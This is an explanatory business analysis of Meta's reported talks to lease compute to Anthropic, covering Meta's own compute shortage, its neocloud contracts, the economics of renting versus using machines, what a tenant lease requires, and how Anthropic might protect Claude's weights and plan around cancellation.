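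## Why would Meta rent out compute while buying it from others?

Meta's reasons for considering Anthropic's offer are harder to see than Anthropic's reasons for making it, because Meta was also short of compute. By June 2026, it had signed contracts that year worth up to $48 billion with two neoclouds, CoreWeave and Nebius. Its executives had also told investors for months that its teams needed more machines than they had.

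### From a fallback to a line of business

On Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (October 29, 2025), Mark Zuckerberg argued for building capacity early in case superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, arrived within a few years. If it took longer, Meta would use the extra machines to improve its recommendations and ads. If Meta had built too much even for that, he said, it could sell the surplus, since outsiders were asking "almost every week" for compute or for access to models through an API. In the worst case, he said, Meta would have built a couple of years too early and would lose some money to depreciation until it needed the capacity.

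Zuckerberg didn't expect this. He said Meta repeatedly built to forecasts it considered aggressive, then found it could profitably use even more compute. The apps and ads business was in a "compute-starved state" because so much capacity went to future projects.

Finance chief Susan Li described the same shortage six months later, on Meta's *First Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026). She said Meta had kept underestimating its compute needs even while adding capacity quickly. If it needed less than planned, she said, it could bring new capacity online more slowly or spend less in later years, but she did not list selling the surplus among those options.

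Zuckerberg raised the idea again at the May 27 shareholder meeting, calling a cloud business "definitely on the table". CNN quoted him as saying that companies were offering to pay "some premium" over Meta's own cost, but that Meta hadn't sold any compute "because we think that we have a use for the compute". *Mark Zuckerberg Just Revealed Meta’s “Break In Case of Emergency” AI Plan*, an investment column by Phillips (2026), quotes more of his answer, including that the option to sell "is partially what gives us confidence in investing in building this out". The option was therefore useful to Meta even before it sold any compute, because it limited the loss from building too much.

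In October and May, Zuckerberg said Meta could sell compute if it had overbuilt. By the July 29 earnings call, he had dropped that condition. Anthropic made its proposal between the May and July statements, but neither company has said that the proposal changed Meta's plans.

### What Zuckerberg and Li said in July

On the July call, Zuckerberg listed "potentially selling compute directly" among the services Meta might offer large customers, alongside its API and its AI agents for businesses. He said Meta was getting many offers "at a significant premium over what we paid for it". He didn't say who made them, how much capacity they covered or how large the premium was.

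JP Morgan analyst Doug Anmuth asked why Meta was buying capacity from other companies if it had so many offers for its own. He suggested the reason might be timing, or that some chips suited training and others inference. Zuckerberg replied that there was "nowhere near enough compute for all the demand", so outsiders and Meta's own teams wanted the same machines.

He described the choice as a trade-off between earning money now and developing products for the future. He said Meta should do some of both, but that it would be "foolish" to give up all its capacity for a quick profit, because AI services built on the same machines would be worth several times as much. For the same reason, he expected a higher margin from "selling intelligence". He mentioned that data centers take a long time to build mainly to explain why Meta has to spend money well before it earns a return.

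Li expected capacity to stay tight across the industry. She called Meta's own models, consumer products and business services the "best and highest ROI use" (return on investment) of its infrastructure, but she counted selling compute directly among those business services. She said being flexible about such opportunities would help Meta pay for construction while still having "the compute when we need it".

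Another analyst, Kenneth Gawrelski of Wells Fargo, asked whether Meta itself planned to use all the capacity it was building through 2027. Li answered that Meta was "supply constrained" and expected to remain so. She said "demand" on the call, and a footnote in Meta's transcript marks the correction to "supply".

The two words have opposite meanings. A demand-constrained company has more machines than it can use, which would be an obvious reason to rent some out. But the rest of Li's answer fits the corrected version, because she then said that even the core business had many profitable uses for more compute. Roytburg (2026), in *Meta stock drops 10% as free cash flow gets crushed*, repeated "demand constrained" that evening but explained it as a shortage of computing power. Li never said directly whether Meta would keep all its capacity for itself.

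### What Meta had agreed to buy

The table shows Meta's known contracts with the two neoclouds.

| Supplier | Announced | Value | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | Before April 2026 | About $14 billion | Not specified |
| Nebius | Late 2025 | About $3 billion over five years | GPU capacity |
| Nebius | March 16, 2026 | $12 billion over five years | Dedicated Nvidia Vera Rubin systems, from early 2027 |
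| Nebius | March 16, 2026 | Up to $15 billion over five years | Whatever Nebius does not sell to other customers |
| CoreWeave | April 9, 2026 | About $21 billion | Dedicated capacity from 2027 through December 2032, including early Vera Rubin systems |

Tom's Hardware reached the $48 billion figure by adding the full value of the March and April contracts. That total includes $15 billion that Meta may never have to pay, because Nebius (2026) plans to offer this part of the capacity to its other customers first and sell Meta only what is left. A note in Meta's accounts, *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), appears to describe the same arrangement without naming the supplier. It gives a maximum of $14.72 billion over five years, which falls if the supplier finds other buyers. Without the $15 billion, the contracts total $33 billion.

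The $48 billion also leaves out older contracts. CoreWeave held $35 billion in contracts with Meta after the April deal, according to Bloomberg Tax's *CoreWeave, Meta Strike Latest $21 Billion Deal for AI Computing* (2026). The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026), which advised Nebius, puts Nebius's earlier deal at about $3 billion. These bring Meta's firm contracts with the two companies to about $50 billion, or up to $65 billion if it had to take all the extra Nebius capacity.

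Meta was also paying to use other companies' AI models. Li cited this cost as one reason Meta's expenses rose in the second quarter, and Tom's Hardware noted that Google had rationed Meta's access to its Gemini models.

Li said in April that the cloud contracts would let Meta "scale more quickly" than with its own data centers alone. In return, Meta took on non-cancelable payments. Its total commitments of this kind, mostly for cloud capacity, servers, networks and data centers, rose from $237.67 billion at the end of March to $349.31 billion at the end of June, according to BTW Media and Meta's earlier filing. If Meta needs less compute than it has ordered, it will still owe this money, but it could recover some of it by moving its own work onto the neoclouds' machines and renting out the ones it owns.

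### When does renting out make sense?

The opportunity cost of a choice is the value of the best alternative it rules out. If Meta rents out a machine, the opportunity cost is whatever its own teams would have done with it. Let *p* be the monthly rent for a unit of compute, after any extra cost of serving a tenant, and let *v* be the value to Meta of the best internal use of that unit over the same month. Meta should rent it out only if:

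*p* > *v*

The cost of owning the unit for a month, *c*, does not appear in this rule. Zuckerberg's remark about a premium implies that *p* is greater than *c*, so a lease would make money. Li's remark about a shortage implies that *v* is greater than *c*, so Meta could also make money by using more machines itself. Both remarks can be true, and neither shows whether *p* or *v* is larger. A company can therefore be short of compute and still be right to rent some out, as long as:

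*c* < *v* < *p*

Suppose a company has five blocks of machines, each costing $100 million a month, and six projects that each need one block. The table shows what the company should do if a tenant offers $250 million or $350 million a month per block.

| Project | Monthly value | At a rent of $250 million | At a rent of $350 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $900 million | Keep | Keep |
| B | $600 million | Keep | Keep |
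| C | $450 million | Keep | Keep |
| D | $300 million | Keep | Rent out the block |
| E | $200 million | Rent out the block | Rent out the block |
| F | $150 million | No block available | No block available |

The company is supply constrained, because project F would be profitable but has no machines. It should still rent out project E's block for $250 million, which leaves it $50 million a month better off. It should not rent out all five blocks at that price, because projects A to D are worth more than the rent. The same logic applies to Zuckerberg's position in July, since the average value of Meta's compute could be far above the market rent while its least valuable projects are worth less than that rent.

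If a neocloud charges *w* for a unit, Meta should buy when *v* is greater than *w*. But Meta gains nothing by renting out a machine and replacing it with an identical one for the same months at the same price. It can gain from doing both only if the two deals differ in some way, such as the dates, the type of machine or the price.

### How valuable are Meta's own uses?

Meta's ad revenue gives a rough sense of how much the machines would have to earn to be worth keeping. Ads brought in $59.4 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or $19.8 billion a month. At the reported maximum, Anthropic would pay about $417 million a month, or 2.1% of Meta's monthly ad revenue. If Meta could use the machines to raise its ad revenue by more than 2.1%, it would earn more by keeping them than by renting them out, leaving aside any difference in running costs.

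A gain of that size is possible. In the first quarter, wider use of one advertising model raised the rate of conversions (actions an advertiser wants, such as purchases) by 1.6% across the major parts of Facebook and Instagram. In the second quarter, Li credited a group of AI improvements with a 15.7% rise in conversions on Facebook. But more conversions don't raise revenue by the same percentage, and Meta doesn't disclose how much computing power these improvements needed. Meta also chose to announce these successes, and it says much less about its least promising projects, which is presumably where the machines it would rent to Anthropic would come from.

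Training is even harder to value, because a better model might earn nothing for years or support a large new business. Zuckerberg called the investment "a big bet". If he is too optimistic about Meta's future products, he will overestimate *v* and keep machines that Meta should rent out.

His argument about "selling intelligence" also depends on demand, because a machine running Meta's models can earn more than the rent only if enough people pay to use the models. Meta had just opened its API to outside developers. Li said the initial results were encouraging but gave no revenue figure.

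Anthropic, by contrast, had more demand than it could serve, and its revenue was about twice its compute costs. This ratio is an average, so an extra machine might bring in less, but it suggests that some machines could be worth more running Claude than running Meta's least valuable projects. If so, Anthropic could pay Meta more than those projects were worth and still make a profit.

However, Meta would be helping a competitor. If the extra capacity let Anthropic win customers that Meta's models would otherwise have won, the rent would have to cover that loss too. The loss would be small if Anthropic could easily get the same machines elsewhere, but larger during a shortage, when it might not be able to.

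### Timing

Tom's Hardware argues that a company can be short of compute one year and have a surplus the next because companies add data center capacity in large blocks, on dates set by earlier forecasts. If a block is finished before the models or products that need it, Meta has machines to spare for a while.

Meta's plans suggest how it could have compute to rent out while buying more from others. In April, Zuckerberg said Meta would introduce its new recommendation technology gradually. Li said the focus for 2026 was on testing new designs before using them more widely in later years. She also said the most important purpose of Meta's investments was to provide inference capacity for personal and business agents. By late July, more than a million businesses were using Meta's agents every week, but the personal agents hadn't launched, so machines intended for them could have been free until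 then.

The dates of the neocloud contracts only partly fit this explanation. The capacity from the March and April deals starts in 2027, so Meta could rent out machines in 2026 and replace them later. But a two-year lease signed in the summer of 2026 would last until the summer of 2028, so for more than a year Meta would be renting machines to Anthropic while paying CoreWeave and Nebius for others.

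Li's comments in July also weaken the case. She said that near-term capacity was generally more valuable than long-term capacity, and that the core business already had profitable uses for more machines. If so, Meta would be giving up compute when it was more valuable than it would be later. Timing better explains a short lease, or one that Meta could end when its own products were ready. Either company could reportedly leave the deal early, which would give Meta that option.

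### Different chips for different work

Some of Meta's chips could be a poor match for the work it most needs to do, and Meta could rent those out while buying others that suit that work better. Besides its Nvidia systems, Meta is installing AMD chips and more than a gigawatt of custom chips developed with Broadcom. Tom's Hardware values Meta's February agreement with AMD at $100 billion for 6 gigawatts.

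Meta could, for example, rent its older Nvidia systems to Anthropic and move its own work to the Vera Rubin systems it has ordered. Anthropic already uses several generations of Nvidia hardware, so older machines might suit it.

There is little evidence that Meta planned such an exchange. No report identifies the chips it discussed with Anthropic, and Zuckerberg didn't take up the idea when Anmuth suggested it. It is also unclear whether the two companies needed machines for different jobs. The Next Web's *Meta commits another $21 billion to CoreWeave* (2026) reports that the new CoreWeave capacity is for inference rather than training, and inference was also the main reason Anthropic rented from SpaceX.

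### A high price for machines available now

A price difference would explain why Meta might both buy and sell compute even if the machines were similar. CoreWeave has a customer for its new capacity until the end of 2032, and this more predictable income could justify a lower price. A tenant that needs working machines immediately and wants to be able to leave early may have to pay much more. Meta could then pay long-term prices for future capacity and charge short-term prices for what it already has.

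SpaceX's leases suggest that such a gap exists. Anthropic rents from SpaceX, and Google has agreed to do so for roughly $920 million a month, according to Tom's Hardware. If Anthropic pays about three times the usual price per megawatt, as SemiAnalysis estimates, Meta would have plenty of room to profit. That is only one firm's estimate, though, and the announcements from CoreWeave and Nebius don't give a price per megawatt for Meta's contracts.

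This explanation is the closest to what Zuckerberg said. He spoke of "some premium" in May. In July he spoke of a "significant premium" and no longer made selling compute depend on having a surplus. The offers may have improved, or he may have become more willing to promote the idea.

Zuckerberg's remarks leave the size of the profit unclear. The premium could be relative to Meta's monthly cost of owning the machines, including electricity and depreciation, or to the price it paid for the hardware. If a tenant offered more than the purchase price over two years, Meta would recover its investment while the machines still had years of use left. If the offer only exceeded the monthly cost, Meta would still depend on what the machines earned after the lease. Zuckerberg also had an interest in making the offers sound attractive, and an offer does not commit anyone to pay.

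### Showing investors a return

Meta's free cash flow fell from $12.4 billion in the first quarter to $784 million in the second. Roytburg puts the average for the previous eight quarters at roughly $12 billion. Meta also issued $24.9 billion of long-term debt in the second quarter and bought back no shares. Its total debt rose from $28.8 billion in September 2025 to $83.7 billion in June 2026.

Roytburg calculated that Meta's plans implied capital expenditure of $39 billion to $47 billion in each of the next two quarters, against operating cash flow of about $32 billion. Amazon, Microsoft and Google could show revenue from cloud customers as a return on similar spending. Meta's return came mostly from better ads and greater use of its apps, which are harder to trace to a particular data center.

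On the July call, Brian Nowak of Morgan Stanley asked which of Meta's new businesses would be first to show investors a measurable return. A lease would be a simple answer, because a large tenant would start paying rent soon after it received the machines. It would also show what an outside company would pay for Meta's compute. Li said selling compute and other business services would give Meta "multiple pathways to generate returns on invested capital". Zuckerberg said Meta shouldn't pursue only long-term projects without proving the markets that already existed.

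This is good evidence that both executives wanted investors to know Meta could sell compute. It is weaker evidence that Meta wanted to sign a lease, because just talking about the option could reassure them. Meta's shares rose 4% on the day of Zuckerberg's comments in May, when he was still saying Meta had a use for all its machines.

Pleasing investors would also be a poor reason to accept less rent than the capacity is worth to Meta's own projects. Meta would give up larger future profits, which are hard to measure, for revenue it could report immediately.

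## What would Meta have to build to sell compute to a rival?

Meta runs some of the world's largest data centers, but it built them for its own apps and models. To rent part of one to Anthropic, it would have to let a competitor's engineers use its machines, promise to keep the machines running, and stop its own staff from looking at what was on them.

### Bloomberg's report of July 1

Sixteen days before the New York Times reported the Anthropic talks, Bloomberg reported that Meta was developing a business to sell its excess compute. Griffin and Wagner's *Meta building cloud business to sell excess AI compute* cited unnamed people familiar with the plans, who described two possible products. Meta could run AI models, including its Muse Spark models, on its own machines and charge developers to use them. It could also sell "raw" computing capacity, as CoreWeave does. A Meta spokesperson declined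 to comment, and the reporters said the strategy could still change.

CNBC confirmed the main point from its own sources. According to MarketScale's *Meta is building a cloud business to sell AI compute*, CNBC reported that Meta would sell outside customers access to its compute but was still deciding whether to lead with raw capacity or hosted models. MarketScale dates CNBC's report to July 2, but SiliconANGLE's *Meta shares jump 9% on reported plan to offer AI infrastructure services* (2026) mentioned CNBC's sources on the evening of July 1.

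Bloomberg's sources described plans that Meta could still change, so MarketScale also went too far in writing that, according to both outlets, a cloud business was no longer in question. On July 9, Mark Zuckerberg confirmed that Meta was exploring selling access to compute, which he said "makes sense" (Dina, 2026, *Zuckerberg*). About a week later, GeekWire wrote that Meta still hadn't committed to becoming a cloud provider.

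Neither product was ready for the general market when Bloomberg's story appeared. eWeek's *Meta AI Compute Plans Raise Big Cloud Questions* (2026) noted on July 5 that only selected partners could use Muse Spark through an API, and that Meta had no compute service for customers to test.

### Meta Compute

On January 12, 2026, Meta began using the name "Meta Compute" for the organisation that builds and runs its data centers. Many articles later used the same name for the planned cloud business. Griffin and Wagner distinguished the two, citing a source who said that the new business was being developed inside Meta Compute.

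When Zuckerberg announced Meta Compute, he said Meta planned to build tens of gigawatts this decade and "hundreds of gigawatts or more over time", according to Axios' *Meta launches new "Meta Compute" initiative to build AI infrastructure* (2026). He divided the work among three people, according to Fortune (2026). Santosh Janardhan, Meta's longtime head of infrastructure, runs the technical design, software, custom chips, and the construction and daily operation of the data centers. Daniel Gross, who cofounded the AI company Safe Superintelligence, plans how much compute Meta will need in later years, where to build it, and how to get the chips and energy. Dina Powell McCormick, Meta's president and vice chair, works with governments to finance and deploy data centers.

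Bloomberg named all three as the leaders of Meta Compute. Mann writes in *How Meta Is Reshaping Its Organization for an AI Computing Blitz* that Janardhan and Gross are its co-heads and both report directly to Zuckerberg. None of the three job descriptions mentions customers. Janardhan's staff could keep a tenant's machines running and Gross's group could work out how many to spare, but Meta would still need people to set prices, negotiate contracts and deal with the tenant's complaints.

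In July, Meta reportedly recruited Dave Brown, who had helped build such a business at Amazon Web Services (AWS). He joined AWS as one of the first engineers on EC2, its service for renting out servers, and rose over nearly 19 years to run its compute and AI services, GeekWire reported. The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed people, reported that he would work under Janardhan at Meta. Amazon confirmed that he would leave at the end of July but did not confirm where he was going.

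Brown's experience would help a cloud business, but his move is weak evidence that Meta had decided to start one. MarketScale's *Meta is hiring AWS's Dave Brown and talking to Anthropic* points out that his reported job centered on building data centers rather than products or sales. Meta would have wanted someone with his skills for that work anyway.

### What one large tenant needs

Anthropic would probably want "bare metal", meaning whole servers on which it installs its own software. Meta would first have to isolate those servers by removing them from the system that assigns work to its own machines, moving them to a separate network, and giving Anthropic control of the accounts. This is easiest if the tenant takes a whole building, as Anthropic did at SpaceX's Colossus 1 site.

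The machines also need fast networks. In a modern AI rack, short copper cables connect the chips, while optical fiber and switches connect the racks. Inference can often run within a few racks, but training needs full speed across the whole site. Meta has built such networks for its own models, but it would have to add private lines to Anthropic's other suppliers so that Anthropic could move models and users' requests between sites.

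Storage matters more for training than for inference. During a training run, engineers regularly save a copy of the unfinished model, called a checkpoint, so they can resume from it after a fault. If storage is slow, thousands of expensive chips wait while the checkpoint saves.

A tenant also needs ordinary processors (CPUs), which coordinate the GPUs and run the tools that AI agents use, such as a web browser or a program that tests code. Tom's Hardware reported that Meta had signed a multi-billion-dollar deal for Amazon's Graviton processors to cover its own CPU shortage. Spare GPUs would be of limited use to Anthropic if Meta couldn't also supply enough CPUs.

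Meta is large enough to supply a rival. Madison Rezaei, an analyst at Bernstein, estimated that Meta had 20 GW of data center capacity and would add 14 GW in the next few years, according to Axios' *Meta stock soars as Mark Zuckerberg explores cloud business* (2026). The 20 GW can't all be working AI capacity, since Epoch AI counts about that much across all 99 sites in its database. It probably includes ordinary data centers and unfinished sites. But a few hundred megawatts would be enough for the reported lease.

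### Repairs and uptime

Large groups of AI chips break down often. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours, mostly because of hardware. Meta still kept the chips doing useful work more than 90% of the time, so it has staff who can run such a site. With a tenant, those staff would have to repair machines without seeing the software running on them, and agree with Anthropic's engineers on whether the hardware or Claude's software had caused a fault.

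A lease normally includes an uptime promise, the share of time the machines will be available. The table applies three possible promises to a rent of $417 million a month, the highest monthly average Anthropic would pay under the reported terms.

| Uptime promise | Downtime allowed in 30 days | Rent for that time |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 7.2 hours | $4.17 million |
| 99.5% | 3.6 hours | $2.09 million |
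| 99.9% | 43 minutes | $0.42 million |

If Meta broke its promise, it might refund the rent for the lost hours. That would not fully compensate Anthropic, which on average earns more from its machines than it pays for them. Anthropic would therefore want larger penalties, or enough machines elsewhere to take over during a breakdown.

The type of building affects how much uptime Meta can promise. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe the large "tents" Meta puts up to bring chips online faster than in a permanent building. They accept that the quality may be lower but think tents suit short, expensive leases. If a tent has less backup equipment, Meta would have to promise less uptime or pay penalties more often.

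They also estimate that most of Meta's new capacity now comes from outside developers and cloud companies. Meta is a customer at those sites, so it might need the owner's permission to bring in Anthropic, and it would depend on the owner to deliver what Meta had promised Anthropic.

Meta would not need a long commitment from the tenant, unlike a neocloud, whose lenders want a customer signed up for several years. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues therefore consider Meta one of very few companies able to offer a large lease that the tenant can leave within months.

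### What a general cloud adds

A public cloud has to serve thousands of customers who will never meet its engineers. According to eWeek, Meta would need public APIs, software to assign work to machines, monitoring tools, billing, access controls, support, uptime agreements and security certifications to offer a credible service. Most of these are simpler in a lease to one tenant.

| | One large tenant | General cloud |
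|---|---|---|
| Getting machines | Meta hands over a fixed block | Customers order what they want online, at any hour |
| Separation | A building or group of racks for the tenant alone | Barriers between many customers on shared equipment |
| Billing | One monthly invoice | Metered charges for every customer and service |
| Proof of security | The tenant inspects the site and negotiates terms | Certifications from independent auditors |
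| Sales and support | A small account team and on-site technicians | A sales force, manuals, training and help desks |
| Unused machines | Few, since the tenant pays for the whole block | A reserve for new customers and sudden demand |

A bank or hospital can't send engineers to inspect every supplier, so it relies on certifications from auditors who check the supplier's controls, often over many months. Anthropic could inspect a single Meta site itself, though its own business customers might still ask for an auditor's report.

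John Dinsdale, chief analyst at Synergy Research Group, doubted that hardware alone would make Meta a successful cloud provider. He told Fierce Network that Meta's main problems would be "capabilities, credibility and competitive positioning", and recalled that Google, which also started out serving consumers, took a long time to learn to serve businesses. Sid Nag of the research firm Tekonyx saw room for a fourth hyperscaler in AI infrastructure, "but not a fourth full stack cloud", and thought Meta would do best selling bare metal to sophisticated buyers, according to Fierce Network's *Meta is building a cloud business to sell excess compute capacity*.

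Both analysts are right that one large lease would not make Meta a full cloud provider. Meta could serve Anthropic without building anything in the right-hand column of the table, so it would learn little from the lease about serving a hospital or a small software company. Serving a customer as demanding as Anthropic would make Meta more credible, but mostly to similar customers.

MarketScale is more optimistic. It argues that Amazon, Microsoft and Google all began by selling infrastructure they had built for themselves, and that Meta is doing the same. But MarketScale also says that Microsoft's cloud extended an existing business selling software to companies. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues suggest Meta could sell AI services to its millions of advertisers, but the people who buy a company's ads rarely choose its servers.

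SpaceX's experience suggests that Meta could sell compute without building a full cloud business. SpaceX agreed to supply large blocks of capacity to Anthropic and then Google, and has a similar agreement with the AI developer Reflection AI. This supports Nag's view that bare-metal AI compute can be a lasting market of its own. It also suggests that Meta's lack of a cloud business, which Reuters's source said had complicated the Anthropic talks, is a problem of contracts and staffing that Meta could solve in months.

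### Protecting Claude from its landlord

A model's weights are the billions of numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer. Anthropic can encrypt the weights on a disk or on their way to Meta's site, but chips ordinarily have to decrypt them, along with the user's question, to compute an answer. While the weights are decrypted, the company that controls the building and the hardware is well placed to steal them.

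Anthropic has published security commitments that cover this kind of theft. It adopted a stricter security standard, ASL-3, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles increasingly dangerous models, includes corporate espionage teams among the attackers the standard should stop, but excludes sophisticated insiders and governments that specifically target Anthropic. A Meta employee with permission to enter the server hall could resemble either a corporate spy or an insider, so it is not clear how the policy applies to a rival landlord.

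Under that standard, Anthropic requires two people to approve access to the weights and limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. The speed limit works because weights are large. Suppose a model takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. At 100 gigabits per second, a thief could copy it in under three minutes:

16,000 gigabits ÷ 100 gigabits per second = 160 seconds

At 0.1 gigabits per second, the copy would take about 44 hours, giving Anthropic time to notice. Neither measure is enough in a rival's building, because Meta's technicians could open a rack without Anthropic's approval and remove a disk without using the network. Anthropic would have to encrypt every disk with keys that Meta never holds, run its own network equipment at the edge of the leased area, and insist on locked racks, cameras and on-site destruction of failed disks.

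Confidential computing goes further by protecting data while the chips are using it. The processor keeps a job in a sealed area of memory that the machine's owner can't normally read. Before Anthropic sends any weights, the hardware produces a signed record of the software it is running. Anthropic checks the signature and releases the decryption key only if nobody has tampered with the software. Nvidia has offered a version of this since its H100 chips.

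Physical access weakens the protection. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail by placing a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory. The device let them extract secret keys from Intel and AMD systems and undermine the checks that Nvidia's version relies on. Intel and AMD don't design their products to withstand such attacks. An attacker would need time alone with the machine, which the data center owner's staff could get much more easily than an outsider could.

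Amazon built its own hardware years ago to solve a similar problem. Its Nitro System moves many server management tasks onto separate chips, and Amazon says its staff cannot log in to a customer's machine. Meta had no outside tenants, so it had less reason to build anything similar. Brown ran the Amazon group responsible for these servers, so he would know what building such a system requires.

### How much would a contract help?

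A lease could forbid Meta from accessing Anthropic's data, require it to report any breach, let Anthropic's auditors inspect the site, and set damages in advance. These terms would discourage Meta as a company from stealing Claude's weights, because getting caught would bring lawsuits and ruin its chances of finding other tenants. They do less to stop a single employee. They also depend on Anthropic discovering the theft, and no court can ensure that every copy is gone.

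Anthropic already accepts some of this risk. Google and Microsoft both host Claude and develop competing models, and SemiAnalysis forecast that Meta would get private access to Claude, which could also mean putting the weights on Meta's machines. But Google and Microsoft have more to lose than Meta, which had no comparable cloud business, because a theft would frighten customers away from cloud businesses that earn them tens of billions of dollars a quarter. Anthropic could limit the damage by keeping its newest models elsewhere and running older or smaller ones at Meta's site, though this would add less capacity for the models in shortest supply.

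Many companies that buy AI services want to know who else handles their data, and some might object to Meta. Anthropic could process those customers' requests at other sites, but each such restriction would make the leased machines less useful.

### What could Meta learn without reading anything?

Even with perfect encryption, Meta would see how much electricity Anthropic used. Power use for inference tends to rise and fall with the working day. A large training run uses more power, and more steadily, often with brief dips when thousands of chips pause together to exchange results. Meta might be able to tell from its power meters when Anthropic began and finished a big run, which would hint at the date of a new model. It would also know how heavily the machines were used and which parts failed most often.

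Network traffic could reveal more. In November 2025, Microsoft researchers described an attack called Whisper Leak, which used the size and timing of encrypted messages to guess the topic of a chatbot conversation. Anthropic could make this harder by padding messages to hide their length and by mixing many users' traffic in one encrypted connection. Hiding the electricity use is more expensive because it means running chips for no useful purpose.

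Anthropic has several suppliers, so Meta would see only part of its activity. The contract could also let Meta use its measurements only to run the site and forbid it to share them with its model developers. That separation would be awkward because Gross co-heads Meta Compute and, according to Bloomberg, is also a leader in Meta Superintelligence Labs, which builds Meta's competing models. He would have to stay out of the details of the lease, or Anthropic would have to trust him to keep his two jobs separate.

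### When Meta wants its machines back

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues consider the right to end the deal early a major attraction for Meta. That right would also make Anthropic's compute supply depend on how well a competitor's research was going.

Meta has faced this problem as a customer. *Meta wants to rent out its spare AI compute* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Google rationed Meta's access to Gemini because it lacked spare compute, so a supplier can restrict a rival without being hostile to it. A lease would protect Anthropic better, because Meta would have to end the contract rather than simply supply less, but Meta would still be tempted to put its own needs first in a shortage.

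If Meta gave 90 days' notice, Anthropic could copy its models to another site in minutes, but finding that site would be the hard part. The danger grows if several landlords are competitors, since a shortage would make them all want their machines back at once. Suppose Anthropic serves its users from ten equal sites that are 85% busy at peak hours. If it loses one, the other nine can carry the load at about 94% of capacity. If it loses two, peak demand would be about 106% of the remaining capacity, and Anthropic would have to turn away about 6% of that demand.

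Anthropic could ask for a longer notice period, a staged return of the machines, or a cancellation fee. Suppose Meta had to pay three months' rent, $1.25 billion, to cancel with nine months remaining. That is about $139 million for each remaining month, so Meta would gain by canceling only if its own teams valued the machines at more than $556 million a month, a third above the rent. The fee would deter Meta from canceling for a small advantage, but not if it believed it was close to a much better model. Anthropic would also find it hard to demand such a fee because it was asking for the right to cancel early itself, according to SiliconANGLE.

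## How much would $10 billion matter to each company?

The reported maximum of about $417 million a month is a third of what Anthropic pays SpaceX. It is small compared with Meta's revenue or Anthropic's compute commitments, but it would be significant beside some smaller items in the two companies' accounts. Meta's profit is harder to estimate because no report gives the number of chips Anthropic would get. The estimates below assume that the companies sign a deal for the full $10 billion, paid in equal monthly installments.

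### Meta's revenue and spending

Meta's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $60.8 billion. If every quarter were the same, $5 billion a year in rent would add about 2%:

$5 billion ÷ (4 × $60.8 billion) = 2.1%

The table compares the rent with other figures that Meta gave in July, using the same length of time for both.

| Meta's figure | Amount | Rent over the same period | Rent as a share |
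|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, second quarter | $60.8 billion | $1.25 billion | 2.1% |
| Planned capital expenditure, 2026 | $130–145 billion | $5 billion | 3.4–3.8% |
| "Other" revenue from its apps, second quarter | $1 billion | $1.25 billion | 125% |
| Free cash flow, second quarter | $784 million | $1.25 billion | 159% |
| Reality Labs revenue, second quarter | $431 million | $1.25 billion | 290% |

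Meta's "Other" revenue comes mainly from paid messaging on WhatsApp and subscriptions. It had just reached $1 billion a quarter for the first time, after growing 73% in a year, and Anthropic's rent could more than double it. The lease would bring in almost three times as much revenue as Reality Labs, the division that makes Meta's glasses and headsets.

However, the full $10 billion would cover only about 26 days of Meta's capital expenditure, which averaged $379 million a day in the third quarter. Gerut reports that a settlement with state attorneys general over young users' safety cut Meta's operating income for that quarter from $22.9 billion to $13 billion, a drop about equal to what Anthropic would pay in two years.

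If Meta had rented out machines it already owned, the rent would have raised second-quarter free cash flow to about $2 billion, before tax, running costs and any revenue Meta lost by giving up the machines. Third-quarter free cash flow would still have been about minus $0.9 billion.

### How many chips could Anthropic rent?

Cloud companies usually price GPUs by the chip-hour, the use of one chip for one hour. An average month has 730 hours, so:

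chips = monthly payment ÷ (730 × price per chip-hour)

GPU rental prices depend heavily on the model. GMI Cloud, a company that rents out Nvidia chips, charges $2.00 an hour for an H100, $2.60 for the newer H200 and $4.00 for the still newer B200. Rallies' *H100 GPU Rental Rates Surge 40% to $2.35/Hour* gives a higher market rate for the H100. The B200's price has been especially unstable, rising from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 in late April on one index (Tunguz, 2026).

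*Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracks posted prices at 75 providers. The median in November was $5.45 for chips released since 2024 and $1.60 for those released from 2020 to 2023. The older group includes cheaper models such as the A100, which probably explains why its median is lower than the H100's price.

| Chip | Price per chip-hour | Chips for $417 million a month |
|---|---|---|
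| Released 2020–2023, median | $1.60 | 357,000 |
| H100, lower price | $2.00 | 285,000 |
| H100, higher price | $2.35 | 243,000 |
| H200 | $2.60 | 220,000 |
| B200, lower price | $4.00 | 143,000 |
| B200, late April | $4.95 | 115,000 |
| Released since 2024, median | $5.45 | 105,000 |

These prices are mostly for renting a few chips at a time. A company that wants 100,000 connected chips may not find them at any posted price. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compares looking for a large cluster to trying to buy drugs. Prices also vary by type of seller. In May, Sarı found that hyperscalers listed the same GPU at three to six times the lowest neocloud price.

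### Checking the method against SpaceX's leases

SpaceX has disclosed the rent and the number of chips for two of its leases, so the same formula gives the price per chip-hour. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 GPUs. Google pays $920 million a month for 110,000, according to Saleem of the technology site Wccftech.

Anthropic: $1.25 billion ÷ (730 × 325,000) = $5.27

Google: $920 million ÷ (730 × 110,000) = $11.46

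At the late-April B200 price of $4.95, the formula would have predicted 346,000 chips for Anthropic, only 6% too many. For Google it would have predicted 255,000, more than twice the real number.

The good result for Anthropic is partly luck, because $4.95 is too high a market price for its mix of GPUs. The lease includes H100s and H200s, which usually rent for much less than a B200. Anthropic seems to be paying well above the market rate, which fits SemiAnalysis's view of the contract. Both leases also include ordinary processors and other equipment, which raises the price per GPU.

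Google may be paying more because it has newer chips or because it needed them urgently. Live in the Future quotes Google describing the lease as short-term "bridge capacity" to meet surging customer demand.

Meta would probably supply fewer chips than posted prices imply, because Anthropic again wanted a large block at short notice with a right to leave. $417 million a month would rent about 108,000 chips at the price Anthropic pays SpaceX, or about 50,000 at Google's price.

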